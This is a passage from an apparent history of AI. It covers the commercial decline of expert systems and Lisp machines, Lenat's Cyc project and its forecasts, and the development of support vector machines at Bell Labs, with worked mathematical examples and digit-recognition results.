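According to Senator, these failures occurred because the main cost of an expert system was acquiring and representing the knowledge. A company that paid $60,000 for a shell still faced that larger cost. The sellers could do this work only by sending consultants, and consulting revenue grows only as fast as the staff. Their investors wanted software companies, which can sell another copy at almost no cost.

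Tool sales did not collapse all at once. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review in a trade newsletter, estimated that American tool sellers earned $104.7 million in 1989, including consulting, up from $87.8 million the year before. The review warned readers not to trust any specific number, but it expressed more confidence that the market was growing and announced that "the AI winter is over".

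The growth came mainly from tools that ran on mainframes, the large central computers where companies kept their records. Sales of these tools doubled to $22 million. Even the two leaders in that market, Aion and AICorp (the maker of KBMS), merged in 1992, and a data-warehousing firm absorbed the combined company three years later.

### Symbolics and the Lisp machine

Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that handles symbols such as words and rules as readily as numbers. It labels each piece of data with its type, which gives programmers a lot of freedom but slows the program down on an ordinary processor. Lisp programs also needed far more memory than most computers of the 1970s had. Bobrow and colleagues explain that the language suited "exploratory programming", in which people work out what a program should do while writing it. Builders of expert systems often had to work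 this way, as XCON's development showed.

In 1974 Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a prototype computer designed to run Lisp. Two companies began selling versions of the design in 1980. Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) had sold only 23 by the end of 1983, each assembled by hand, and filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Symbolics, which Knight joined, had 58% of a $200 million market in 1986. Its machines had windows, a mouse and online manuals with links, all unusual at the time.

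But ordinary computers were improving quickly, as the number of transistors on a general-purpose chip doubled about every 18 months under Moore's law. A specialized chip is worth a high price only while it outperforms ordinary ones, and Symbolics had to pay for its improvements from far fewer sales than the makers of ordinary chips. Sun Microsystems workstations ran Lisp less well than Symbolics machines, but they cost about half as much and could run everything else a company used.

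Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The company had signed ten-year leases in 1986 on offices it turned out not to need, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. By 1999 a general-purpose computer from Digital could imitate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of the original. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave neural network researchers the power they needed.

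### Which explanation fits best

Hardware prices explain what happened to Symbolics better than what happened to the companies that sold expert system shells. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would drop Lisp for C, a standard language that ran on ordinary computers. It was the first major expert systems firm to do so, and it still lost $10 million three years later.

Poor fit with company databases explains more. An expert system that approved loans needed the customer's records. If it was written in Lisp, the company's programmers had to connect it to databases that used other languages. Few of them knew Lisp, and those who did were expensive. Phillips concludes that companies deployed very few of the systems built in the 1980s. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation, which several employees may handle over several days. The database connects their work, and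 an expert system can only be an addition to it. The success of mainframe tools in 1989 supports this explanation, since those tools ran on the computers that held the data.

Phillips puts much of the blame on management, and there are plenty of examples. Symbolics once shipped machines that did not work so that it could record the sales, and repaired the machines afterwards. Many founders came straight from universities and talked to customers about forward and backward chaining instead of the customers' problems. But Knight thought Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better managers. Academic origins also did little harm to relational databases, which store data in linked tables. According to Communications of the ACM, they too began as bold ideas in research laboratories, and start-ups with close university ties sold them. Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful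 businesses.

The comparison with databases suggests that upkeep mattered most. A company's database staff did not need to understand how its engineers or underwriters made judgments, but an expert system needed staff who could both run it and understand those judgments for as long as the company used it. Digital had 59 technical employees maintaining its expert systems by 1989, and few companies could afford anything similar. Better managers or cheaper computers would have reduced this cost but not removed it, because the method itself required such staff.

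Dependence on government funding made the fall steeper. DARPA had funded a large part of the AI market, and firms with strong academic connections had won many of the early contracts. Inference, which built the American Express program, had fewer such connections, so it had to find commercial customers early. This helped it survive the cuts.

### What became of the early systems

The sellers' fate is weak evidence of whether their customers' systems worked. In *Early Expert-Systems* (*MIS Quarterly*), Gill (1995) used the telephone to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalog and collected detailed information on each one. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned by their owners, while about a third continued to thrive.

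Many of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals. Gill found that management problems were more important causes of their short lives: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Priorities changed, for example, at the airline Northwest Orient, which was using KEE to build a system that would get the highest possible price for each seat. Partway through the project, the airline merged with Republic Airlines, decided that the work was a distraction, and stopped it.

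Gill's survival rate of one third is hard to judge without a comparison group, since companies also retire ordinary software. The catalog probably overrepresented systems that their builders considered successes, in which case the rate for all expert systems would be lower. Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate. Losing a developer does more damage when thousands of rules interact in ways that only the developer understands, as Digital's long apprenticeships for XCON's maintainers suggest. Gill's results are strong evidence against the claim that most of these programs never worked, but weaker evidence that the method did not contribute to their short lives.

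Some businesses were satisfied. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, some of which cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. Almost all of these records dated from 1986 or later, so companies were still reporting new uses while the suppliers were failing. However, people rarely publish papers about systems they have abandoned.

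### Rules under other names

Gaines rejects the view that expert systems simply failed. He argues that AI methods tend to stop being called AI once people understand them, which he calls the Michie effect after the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. Neuron Data, which had sold a shell called Nexpert, became Blaze Software and adapted its tools to "business rules", statements of company policy, such as who qualifies for a discount, that sit between a database and the screens employees use. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their own products, and network security systems came to rely on rules too.

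Gaines lists tax and building codes among the material that companies put into such software. Tax law suits the method because lawmakers have already written down most of the conditions and consequences. Developers don't have to interview an expert to find the income limit for a deduction, and the government announces any change to it. Knowledge acquisition is therefore much less of a bottleneck for tax programs than it was for MYCIN.

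Some systems did take over an expert's judgment, as their promoters had promised. The drug company Eli Lilly used one to monitor its fermentation tanks. It saved a specialist named Phil 40 hours of work a month, and colleagues called it "Phil in a box". As a sensible protection against brittleness, it paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusions were uncertain.

Ordinary software did adopt the technique of keeping rules separate from the program that applies them, but this does not make the forecasts of the 1980s correct. The plan to capture scarce expertise on a large scale, which had attracted the investment, mostly did not survive. Business rules for the most part carry out decisions that managers have already made, and even a specialist whom Gaines cites in their favor insists that they are not expert systems.

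### The turn to probability

Research moved toward methods that could handle uncertainty and, increasingly, learn from data. Pearl's Bayesian networks kept part of the older approach, because he envisaged human experts defining the relationships in a model. Such a system could still explain a conclusion by showing the chain of relationships behind it.

IBM's speech recognition group relied much less on experts. Many researchers thought that a computer would need general knowledge to understand sentences. For instance, a listener knows that "flies" is a verb in "time flies like an arrow" and part of a noun in "fruit flies like a banana" because fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Communications of the ACM describes how the group, under Fred Jelinek, used word statistics instead. Its method, a hidden Markov model, relied on how often one word follows another in English text. In simplified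 form, the program gives each candidate word a score:

score = P(sound | word) × P(word | previous word)

Suppose the previous word was "wheat" and the sound fits "flower" slightly better than "flour", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If "flour" follows "wheat" once in 100 times and "flower" once in 10,000, "flour" scores 0.004 and "flower" 0.00005. The program picks "flour", although it contains no facts about baking.

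These statistics required a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM's largest source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had digitized while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar methods to translation, also with great success, and by the end of the 1990s a home computer could transcribe continuous speech.

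## Cyc and the claim that enough rules would give general intelligence

Most buyers of expert systems wanted help with jobs like approving credit or configuring computers, but a few people expected such programs to become generally intelligent. If nobody had, we could learn little from the decline of expert systems about whether today's approach will produce general intelligence. The most determined of these few was Douglas Lenat, who spent almost 40 years on Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with.

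### Forecasts of human-level AI in the 1980s

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, wanted to know whether earlier overoptimism about AI was a reason to discount current forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past predictions for it and concluded, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. He thought the evidence on the early 1980s was mixed, but believed the excitement then was mainly about narrow commercial programs.

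Part of his evidence was a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain, which has little to do with expert systems.

Press articles were also more restrained than their headlines. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer wrote that expert systems had no better claim to intelligence than many conventional programs. Senior researchers gave similar warnings at the 1984 panel on an "AI winter".

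They had reason to be careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Muehlhauser found that people in the field knew the early forecasts had failed, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

The count of three is probably too low. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had assembled the collection, and about 70% of it came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser found several other forecasts in his own reading and suspected there were many more. He also knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005, so it is hard to know what most researchers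 privately expected in the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation Project had also aimed well beyond narrow programs.

One forecast outside the three came from Lenat and Stanford's Edward Feigenbaum. They tied it directly to the success of expert systems.

### From brittle programs to common sense

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, started from the claim that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it contains. Their example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allows about 43 million structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 15 million, and rules for reading a mass spectrometer, which weighs fragments of the molecule, cut it to 1.3 million. Basic chemistry removed some more, and rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data left a single structure.

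MYCIN and XCON also had simple inference engines, so Lenat and Feigenbaum supposed that AI needed more knowledge rather than a new method of reasoning. A program might need 50 to 1,000 rules to perform a narrow task competently, but with only those rules it would still be brittle. They imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that the car has measles.

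Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that people are less brittle than expert systems because they can fall back on broader knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general knowledge of electronics, try switching the circuit off and on, or remember what worked the last time the car wouldn't start. Their Breadth Hypothesis held that coping with the unexpected takes general knowledge, plus knowledge of distant subjects to draw analogies from. They admitted that they had less hard evidence for it than for their claim about specific knowledge.

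Reading seemed to require equally broad knowledge. In "the ink is in the pen", the pen is for writing, while in "the box is in the pen" it is probably an enclosure. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader tells the meanings apart by knowing how big pens and boxes usually are.

Learning also required a large stock of knowledge. In the 1970s Lenat had written AM, a program that began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped producing worthwhile results. A successor, Eurisko, could also invent rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed how little knowledge both programs started with.

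A program could get knowledge by reading only if it already had a lot of it, so people had to enter the first part by hand, which Lenat (1995) called priming the pump. People type in facts at a fairly constant rate, but a program should read faster the more knowledge it has, so past some threshold it would add facts faster than people could. Eventually it would run out of human writing to read and would have to do its own research.

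The estimate of the threshold was the weakest part of the argument. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program would need 20% to 50% of what everyone knows, because conversation and analogy would fail too often if it recognized fewer concepts. To calculate a percentage, they had to assume that useful analogies are spread evenly across all concepts, and they said they lacked the data to check this.

### The 1987 predictions

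They put the total of common knowledge at about a million "frames", each a record of one concept and its properties. One estimate came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, was 800,000, based on four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood.

They predicted that building a knowledge base of under a million frames would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and one decade. Entering knowledge by hand and learning from language "may each take about one decade". After both stages, in the mid-2000s if counted from Cyc's start in 1984, the system would have "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Discovery of new knowledge would follow, in a three-decade research program.

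Lenat and Feigenbaum saw overwhelming evidence that knowledge matters, strong evidence for breadth, a moderate basis for the three stages, and only "suggestive evidence" that the work could be done before 2000. A profile, *Doug Lenat: A Twenty Year Bet*, opens with Lenat's remark that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing the world should take it. If he meant Cyc, as the title implies, he knew the project was a long shot.

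They also wrote that most AI researchers did not find their hypotheses obvious. This fits Muehlhauser's conclusion, because it means Cyc was a minority project even among people who built expert systems. They were also dismissive of the alternatives, and included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes they thought would not come true.

### One everyday fact in Cyc

Lenat and Feigenbaum used a two-sentence story as a test: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although the story doesn't mention it. Much of the work is done by one everyday fact, that people have to be alive to feel anything. In a simplified form of CycL, Cyc's logical language, and with invented names, the fact might look like this:

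```
(implies
  (and (isa ?E Feeling) (feltBy ?E ?P) (time ?E ?T))
  (aliveAt ?P ?T))
```

The question marks indicate variables. If E is a feeling, P is the person who has it and T is when it happens, then P is alive at T.

CycL treats each event as an object, so that people can add details to it later. The story becomes two objects: Death1, which happens to Napoleon, and Sadness1, which Wellington feels and which Death1 causes. To answer whether Wellington outlived Napoleon, an inference engine could then reason as follows:

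1. One person outlived another if the first was alive at some time after the second died.
2. Death1 caused Sadness1, and effects come after their causes, so Sadness1 came after Napoleon's death.
3. Sadness is a kind of feeling, so the rule above applies, and Wellington was alive at the time of Sadness1.
4. Wellington therefore outlived Napoleon.

Even this short chain needs three more pieces of common sense: what "outlived" means, that causes come before their effects, and that sadness is a feeling. Somebody had to enter each one, and Lenat's team estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including working out what it should be and debugging it.

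Everyday rules also have exceptions. Cyc could mark a rule as true by default, so that "birds fly" could hold in general but not for penguins. It also sorted its statements into contexts called microtheories. The rule that the dead have no feelings, for example, belongs in a context for real life, because a ghost in a novel can grieve.

The example leaves out the hardest step, translating the English into the two objects. Readers assume that the death caused the sadness, although this is not stated in the story.

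### What Lenat's team built

Cyc began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation Project. Lenat's staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, looking less for the stated facts than for what the writer assumed readers knew. One such assumption was that if a factory uses up coke and ore to make metal, the metal must be worth more than the coke and ore. In 1995 the team became a separate company, Cycorp.

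Liu (2025) pieced together the project's history from papers, talks, news reports and deleted web pages. By Liu's count, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions (single statements in CycL), took 2,000 person-years of work and cost $200 million. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A broad knowledge base for $50 million and 200 person-years | Four times the money and ten times the labor, without the expected takeoff in learning |
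| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for reading to take over | In 2023, staff still checked every new rule by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc learns by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006, a system for turning English into CycL got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |

Before Cyc's first two decades were up, Feigenbaum (2003) conceded the main point, that computers could not yet "read and understand as well as a human", and wrote that understanding was the part that lagged. Lenat kept postponing his target date for Cyc. In 2015 he estimated that the groundwork was 95% complete, and the next year he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and turned to selling it.

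The one sign of the predicted acceleration is Liu's calculation that an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. But much of the later material may have been business rules that customers had already written down, which are easier to enter than common sense. A sevenfold saving over several decades is also modest for a process in which each addition was supposed to make the next one easier.

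Reasoning turned out to be harder than Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected. Cyc's general inference engine was too slow for its large knowledge base, so the team kept adding specialized engines, eventually more than 1,100. In 2007 the team noticed that Cyc ran faster with the general engine switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off for good. Facts alone were not enough, though this does not strictly refute Lenat and Feigenbaum, who had counted methods of reasoning as a kind of knowledge.

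Cyc found customers. In 2005 about half of Cycorp's revenue came from American government agencies. One product was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists that analysts could query in restricted English. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped researchers search records of heart surgery. A researcher typed a phrase, chose among the interpretations Cyc offered, and got back matching patients.

The Cleveland project provides the best evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis. According to Lenat, 95% of the assertions that Cyc used in answering the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base before the project began. No outsider appears to have checked this figure, and it doesn't show that a program without common sense would have done worse. Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses resembled what Oracle and IBM sold, and found no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage. Some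 former employees wrote online that programmers often got results by hand-coding a solution for each customer, though Liu treats these accounts as unverified.

### Wrong idea or too little of it?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thought the plan was mistaken in principle. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, he objected that they had gone from broad intuitions to a construction plan without a theory of how symbols in a computer come to mean anything. In his view, the meaning of a statement depends on how and where someone uses it. For example, an encyclopedia can contain a true sentence about ink, but a reader has to connect that sentence to actual ink. Smith also held that intelligence involves taking part in the world as well as describing it.

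If Smith was right, another 70 million assertions would have made little difference. Cyc's record is what he would have expected, but it would look much the same if Cyc's idea was sound and translating English into logic was too difficult at the time. Language models have learned mostly from text, without handling pens or boxes, yet they cope well with sentences like the ones about the pen. That counts against the view that a program must act in the world before it can make sense of such sentences. But language models learn what words mean from how people use them, which is closer to Smith's view of meaning than to a list of definitions in CycL.

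Lenat's defense was that Cyc needed more time. In a keynote talk, Lenat (2019) said that neural networks had needed fast chips and large amounts of data, while symbolic systems had needed solutions to about 150 technical obstacles and an initial base of knowledge. Others have sympathized. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls him the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat*, considers Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

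Cyc cost $200 million, or about $5 million a year, which is cheap by current standards. Liu notes that training a single large language model came to cost around $100 million. But Cyc received far more than Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated it would need. A defender can say that they underestimated the job, but then nobody knows how much work would be enough, and a forecast that allows for any amount of further work can't be proved wrong.

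The complaint that Cyc never had a proper test is fairer, although Cycorp was largely responsible for that. The company published no results on public benchmarks. It released a small part of Cyc for free in 2001 and offered a larger version to researchers, but later withdrew both. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who favor symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that outsiders would find it very hard to tell what the project had accomplished. Neural networks also spent decades out of favor, but anyone could measure their improvement once the necessary chips and data were available.

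Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been right that a program needs broad knowledge of the world to handle ordinary language. They were wrong that people would have to enter the first part of that knowledge by hand. Lenat came close to accepting this in his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023. Cyc still could not read well enough to learn from books, and he and Marcus judged that the language models ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood English better than Cyc did. They hoped that such models could translate English into CycL.

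## Support vector machines at Bell Labs and the bet of 1995

While Lenat's staff were typing common-sense knowledge into Cyc, the Adaptive Systems Research Department at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey was trying to teach computers a much smaller skill, reading handwritten digits. Law's *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* describes how the department prepared thousands of digit images from the United States Postal Service to train and test neural networks. The support vector machine came out of the same department in the early 1990s. Its inventors and the builders of neural networks worked in neighboring offices, tested their programs on the same digits and published papers together. In 1995 Larry Jackel, the head of the department, and Vladimir Vapnik, the SVM's chief theorist, made two bets about the future of neural networks.

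### The widest gap as a formula

To train an SVM, somebody gives each example a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and writes the example as a list of numbers x. For a digit image of 16 by 16 pixels, x is the 256 gray levels. The boundary consists of the points where

w · x + b = 0

The list w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The dot product w · x multiplies each weight by its number and adds the results. Points where w · x + b is positive fall in one class, and points where it is negative fall in the other.

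Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary where it was, so the method needs a fixed scale. By convention, the nearest examples on either side have totals of exactly +1 and −1. Every example then satisfies

y (w · x + b) ≥ 1

On this scale the gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The smallest ‖w‖ therefore gives the widest gap, so training minimizes ½‖w‖² subject to the condition above. For example, if there is only one feature, and one class has an example at 1 and the other at 5, the solution is w = 0.5 and b = −1.5, which puts the boundary at 3 and makes the gap 4 wide.

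### Soft margins

This version of the method tolerates no errors on the training data, so a single bad example can do a lot of damage. If someone adds an example at 2 with the same label as the one at 5, the boundary has to move to 1.5 and the gap shrinks from 4 to 1. If the added example is at 0 instead, no boundary can separate the two labels.

Boser and colleagues used this sensitivity in 1992. The digits that most influenced the boundary were often meaningless or ambiguous scrawls, so a person could look through them and throw out the bad ones. Removing them lowered the error rate on new digits.

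Cortes and Vapnik dealt with the problem inside the method three years later. Their "soft margin" lets an example violate the gap at a price. Each example gets a number ξ (the Greek letter xi), which is zero or more and measures the size of its violation. In the form that later became standard, training means:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σξ

subject to y (w · x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ

An example inside the gap but on the correct side has a ξ between 0 and 1, and an example on the wrong side has a ξ above 1. The symbol Σ adds up the violations of all the examples. The designer chooses C, the penalty for violations. A very large C makes the boundary fit almost every example. With a moderate C and enough ordinary examples near 1 and 5, the boundary stays at 3 and the stray example counts as an error.

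Cortes and Vapnik chose to minimize the sum of the violations because this can be done efficiently. Minimizing the number of errors would seem more natural, but that problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method of solving it stays practical as the data grow.

### Why training has a single optimum

An SVM is trained by minimizing a quantity that is convex, or bowl-shaped: its value midway between any two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of its values at those settings. It has no higher dips where a program could get stuck, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest value wherever it starts.

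Neural networks lack this property even when they are tiny. Yann LeCun, who built the department's best-known networks, gave the smallest possible example in a 2007 talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* His network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and must output whatever number it receives. In a simplified version, the network multiplies the input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 work perfectly, and so do −1 and −1, but with the weights halfway between them, 0 and 0, the network always outputs zero. The error therefore has two low points with a ridge between them, and which one the network reaches depends on where training starts.

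Two people who trained an SVM on the same data, with the same kernel and the same C, would get the same classifier, whereas two neural networks with different random starting weights could end up with different error rates. How much this mattered in practice was debatable. In the same talk, LeCun said that large networks have many low points but that most are about equally good, so training gives consistent results. On this view, inconsistent results come mainly from networks that are barely big enough for their task.

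### The decision rule and the exclusive-or problem

At the optimum, w turns out to be a weighted sum of training examples, and only the support vectors have weights above zero. These are the examples on the edge of the gap or in violation of it. The classifier can therefore work without w, by comparing a new example x with each support vector xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

The label yᵢ determines whether a support vector counts for or against the positive class, αᵢ is its weight, and the kernel K measures how similar the support vector is to the new example x. If f(x) is positive, x belongs to the positive class. The boundary is straight when the kernel is the dot product, and other kernels give curved boundaries.

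The exclusive-or problem is a standard illustration. It has four points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each labeled with the product of its coordinates. The first two points are therefore positive and the last two negative, and each pair sits at opposite corners of a square.

No straight line separates the two positive points from the two negative ones. If one did, w · x + b would be positive at the center of the square, (0, 0), because the center is halfway between the positive points and its value is the average of theirs. But the center is also halfway between the negative points, so its value would have to be negative too. This is the smallest case of a general limit. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that linear predictors cannot learn parity, which here means whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Minsky and Papert had emphasized such cases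 in their 1969 criticism of single-layer networks.

The kernel (x · z)² solves the problem. Multiplying it out for two points x and z gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

This is the dot product that would result from first replacing each point (x₁, x₂) with three numbers, (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²). In the three-dimensional space of these numbers, the four points look like this:

| Point | Label | Position in the new space |
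|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | (1, √2, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | (1, √2, 1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −√2, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −√2, 1) |

A flat boundary now separates the classes easily, because the middle number is positive for one class and negative for the other. The gap is 2√2, or about 2.8. The SVM finds this boundary by giving all four points a weight of ⅛ and setting b to zero:

f(x) = ⅛ [(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)²] = x₁x₂

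So the trained classifier multiplies the two coordinates, the same rule that generated the labels. The program doesn't need to calculate the three-dimensional positions, because the kernel gives their dot products directly. An example this small could be solved without that shortcut, but larger problems depend on it. Cortes and Vapnik pointed out that a curved boundary of degree 4 or 5 in 200 dimensions may correspond to a flat one in a billion dimensions.

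The example also shows how much the choice of kernel matters. The kernel (x · z)³ is more complicated than (x · z)² but can't separate these four points. Reversing the signs of both coordinates reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the classifier can't put (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on one side and the remaining two points on the other. The usual remedy is to add 1 to the dot product before raising it to a power, which brings in the lower powers too.

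### What Vapnik's theory guarantees

In a billion dimensions, many different boundaries can usually separate a few thousand examples into two classes, and most of them will do badly on new examples. Vapnik's theory explained why the boundary with the widest gap between the classes is more likely to do well.

Counting an SVM's support vectors gives one bound on its expected error rate, whatever the number of dimensions. Suppose the SVM makes no errors on its training data. Removing an example that isn't a support vector and retraining doesn't move the boundary, so the removed example still falls on the correct side. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out, so the expected error rate on new examples is no higher than the expected share of support vectors in the training data. In one of Cortes and Vapnik's experiments, each classifier had fewer than 200 support vectors out of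 7,300 training digits, which put the bound at about 3%. The actual error rate was at most 1.5%.

A more general argument uses capacity, the range of patterns a method could fit. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured capacity by what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of boundaries can separate under every possible labeling. For straight lines on a sheet of paper it is three, because any four points have some labeling, like that of the exclusive-or problem, that no line can reproduce. The theory guarantees that, with high probability, the error rate on new examples is at most the error rate on the training data plus an allowance that grows with capacity and shrinks as the number of examples grows. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik recommended minimizing the sum of the two and illustrated the gains on zip codes. Requiring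 a wide gap does this by limiting capacity, even when there are a great many dimensions.

These guarantees hold only if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A classifier trained on American envelopes has no guarantee on French ones, on which a 1 is often written with a long upstroke. A designer also can't use the theory to work out beforehand which kernel will suit a problem. With a badly chosen kernel, an SVM may fit all its training data but need nearly every example as a support vector, in which case the cap on its error rate is close to 100%.

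Most importantly for the dispute over neural networks, the guarantees are upper limits on error. They can show that a method will do well, but a method without a useful limit may also do well.

### Two methods in one department

LeCun arrived at Bell Labs in October 1988 with the code for a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and uses the same weights at every position. He told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the department gave him a big computer and about 7,000 zip code digits, a data set that seemed huge at the time. Within two months his network had beaten every earlier result on that data set.

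The SVM grew out of older work on statistical learning. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, this work continued in Soviet journals and American engineering journals during the 1970s, when AI researchers had turned to symbolic methods such as MYCIN's rules. Vapnik brought this tradition to Bell Labs, where he shared an office with Isabelle Guyon. She had compared neural networks with kernel methods in Paris in 1989.

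Guyon recalls heated discussions with Vapnik, who was promoting his own algorithm from the 1960s. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for neural networks. Three months before the couple moved to Berkeley, Boser decided to program Vapnik's algorithm instead. It worked well with straight boundaries, and Vapnik suggested adding products of features to get curved ones. Guyon proposed using a kernel, an idea from a Soviet algorithm of the 1960s. Vapnik resisted at first because its inventors had belonged to a rival team at his institute in Russia, but Boser tried the kernel anyway. Ananthaswamy notes in *Machine Learning's Arc Of History* that Guyon did not get enough credit for SVMs in the 1990s.

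LeCun and Vapnik often argued about the merits of their methods, and LeCun recounts the argument in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014). Vapnik's main point was that SVMs had a clear way of controlling capacity, and he worried that neural networks had nothing as good. LeCun replied that neural networks have a finite VC dimension, so there are limits on their errors too. He also considered controlling capacity less important than the ability to compute complicated functions with a reasonable amount of work.

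LeCun's other objection was that SVMs did not learn features. An SVM stores some of its training examples and measures how closely a new input matches each one, which LeCun once called "glorified template matching". He got into trouble for the remark, but it is a fair description of the decision rule above. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a single column of dark pixels, with white pixels counted as zero. If the digit moves one column to the right, the new image shares no dark pixels with the old one, and their dot product is zero. To treat the two images alike, an SVM needs training examples in both positions or some preparation of the images. In a convolutional network, the filter that detects the stroke in one position also detects it in the other.

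They worked together despite the disagreement. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) compared methods of reading digits, and its 11 authors included Vapnik, Cortes and Guyon. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a joint abstract by LeCun, Bengio and colleagues from their time at AT&T Labs, presented neural networks and SVMs as two of the few methods that could handle large amounts of complicated data.

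### The contest on handwritten digits

Cortes and Vapnik trained their SVMs on 7,300 postal digits and tested them on 2,000 others. They compared the results with other results, some published and some their own.

| Classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| People | 2.5% |
| SVM with a curved boundary (degree 2 to 7) | 4.2% to 4.7% |
| LeNet1, LeCun's five-layer convolutional network | 5.1% |
| Best two-layer neural network | 6.6% |
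| SVM with a straight boundary | 12.0% |
| Decision trees | 16% to 17% |

The best SVM misread about 84 digits and LeNet1 about 102. With a test set this small, a difference of 18 digits could easily be luck. A stronger result is that the error rate hardly changed (4.4% and 4.3%) between degree 3 and degree 7, even though the number of dimensions grew from about a million to about 10 million billion. The average number of support vectors rose only from 148 to 190. Vapnik's theory had predicted this result, which would have surprised anyone who thought that a model with far more parameters than examples must fail on new data.

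A larger test used 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, which became the basis of a standard benchmark called MNIST. The organizers allowed only two weeks, so Cortes and Vapnik trained just one kind of SVM and did not prepare the images. It misread 1.1% of the test digits. In their report, the organizers called this accuracy remarkable because, unlike the other leading classifiers, the SVM used no knowledge of the geometry of images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed its accuracy, because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of the pixels. LeCun's group, by contrast, had developed its newer network, LeNet4, by running a series of experiments and studying the errors.

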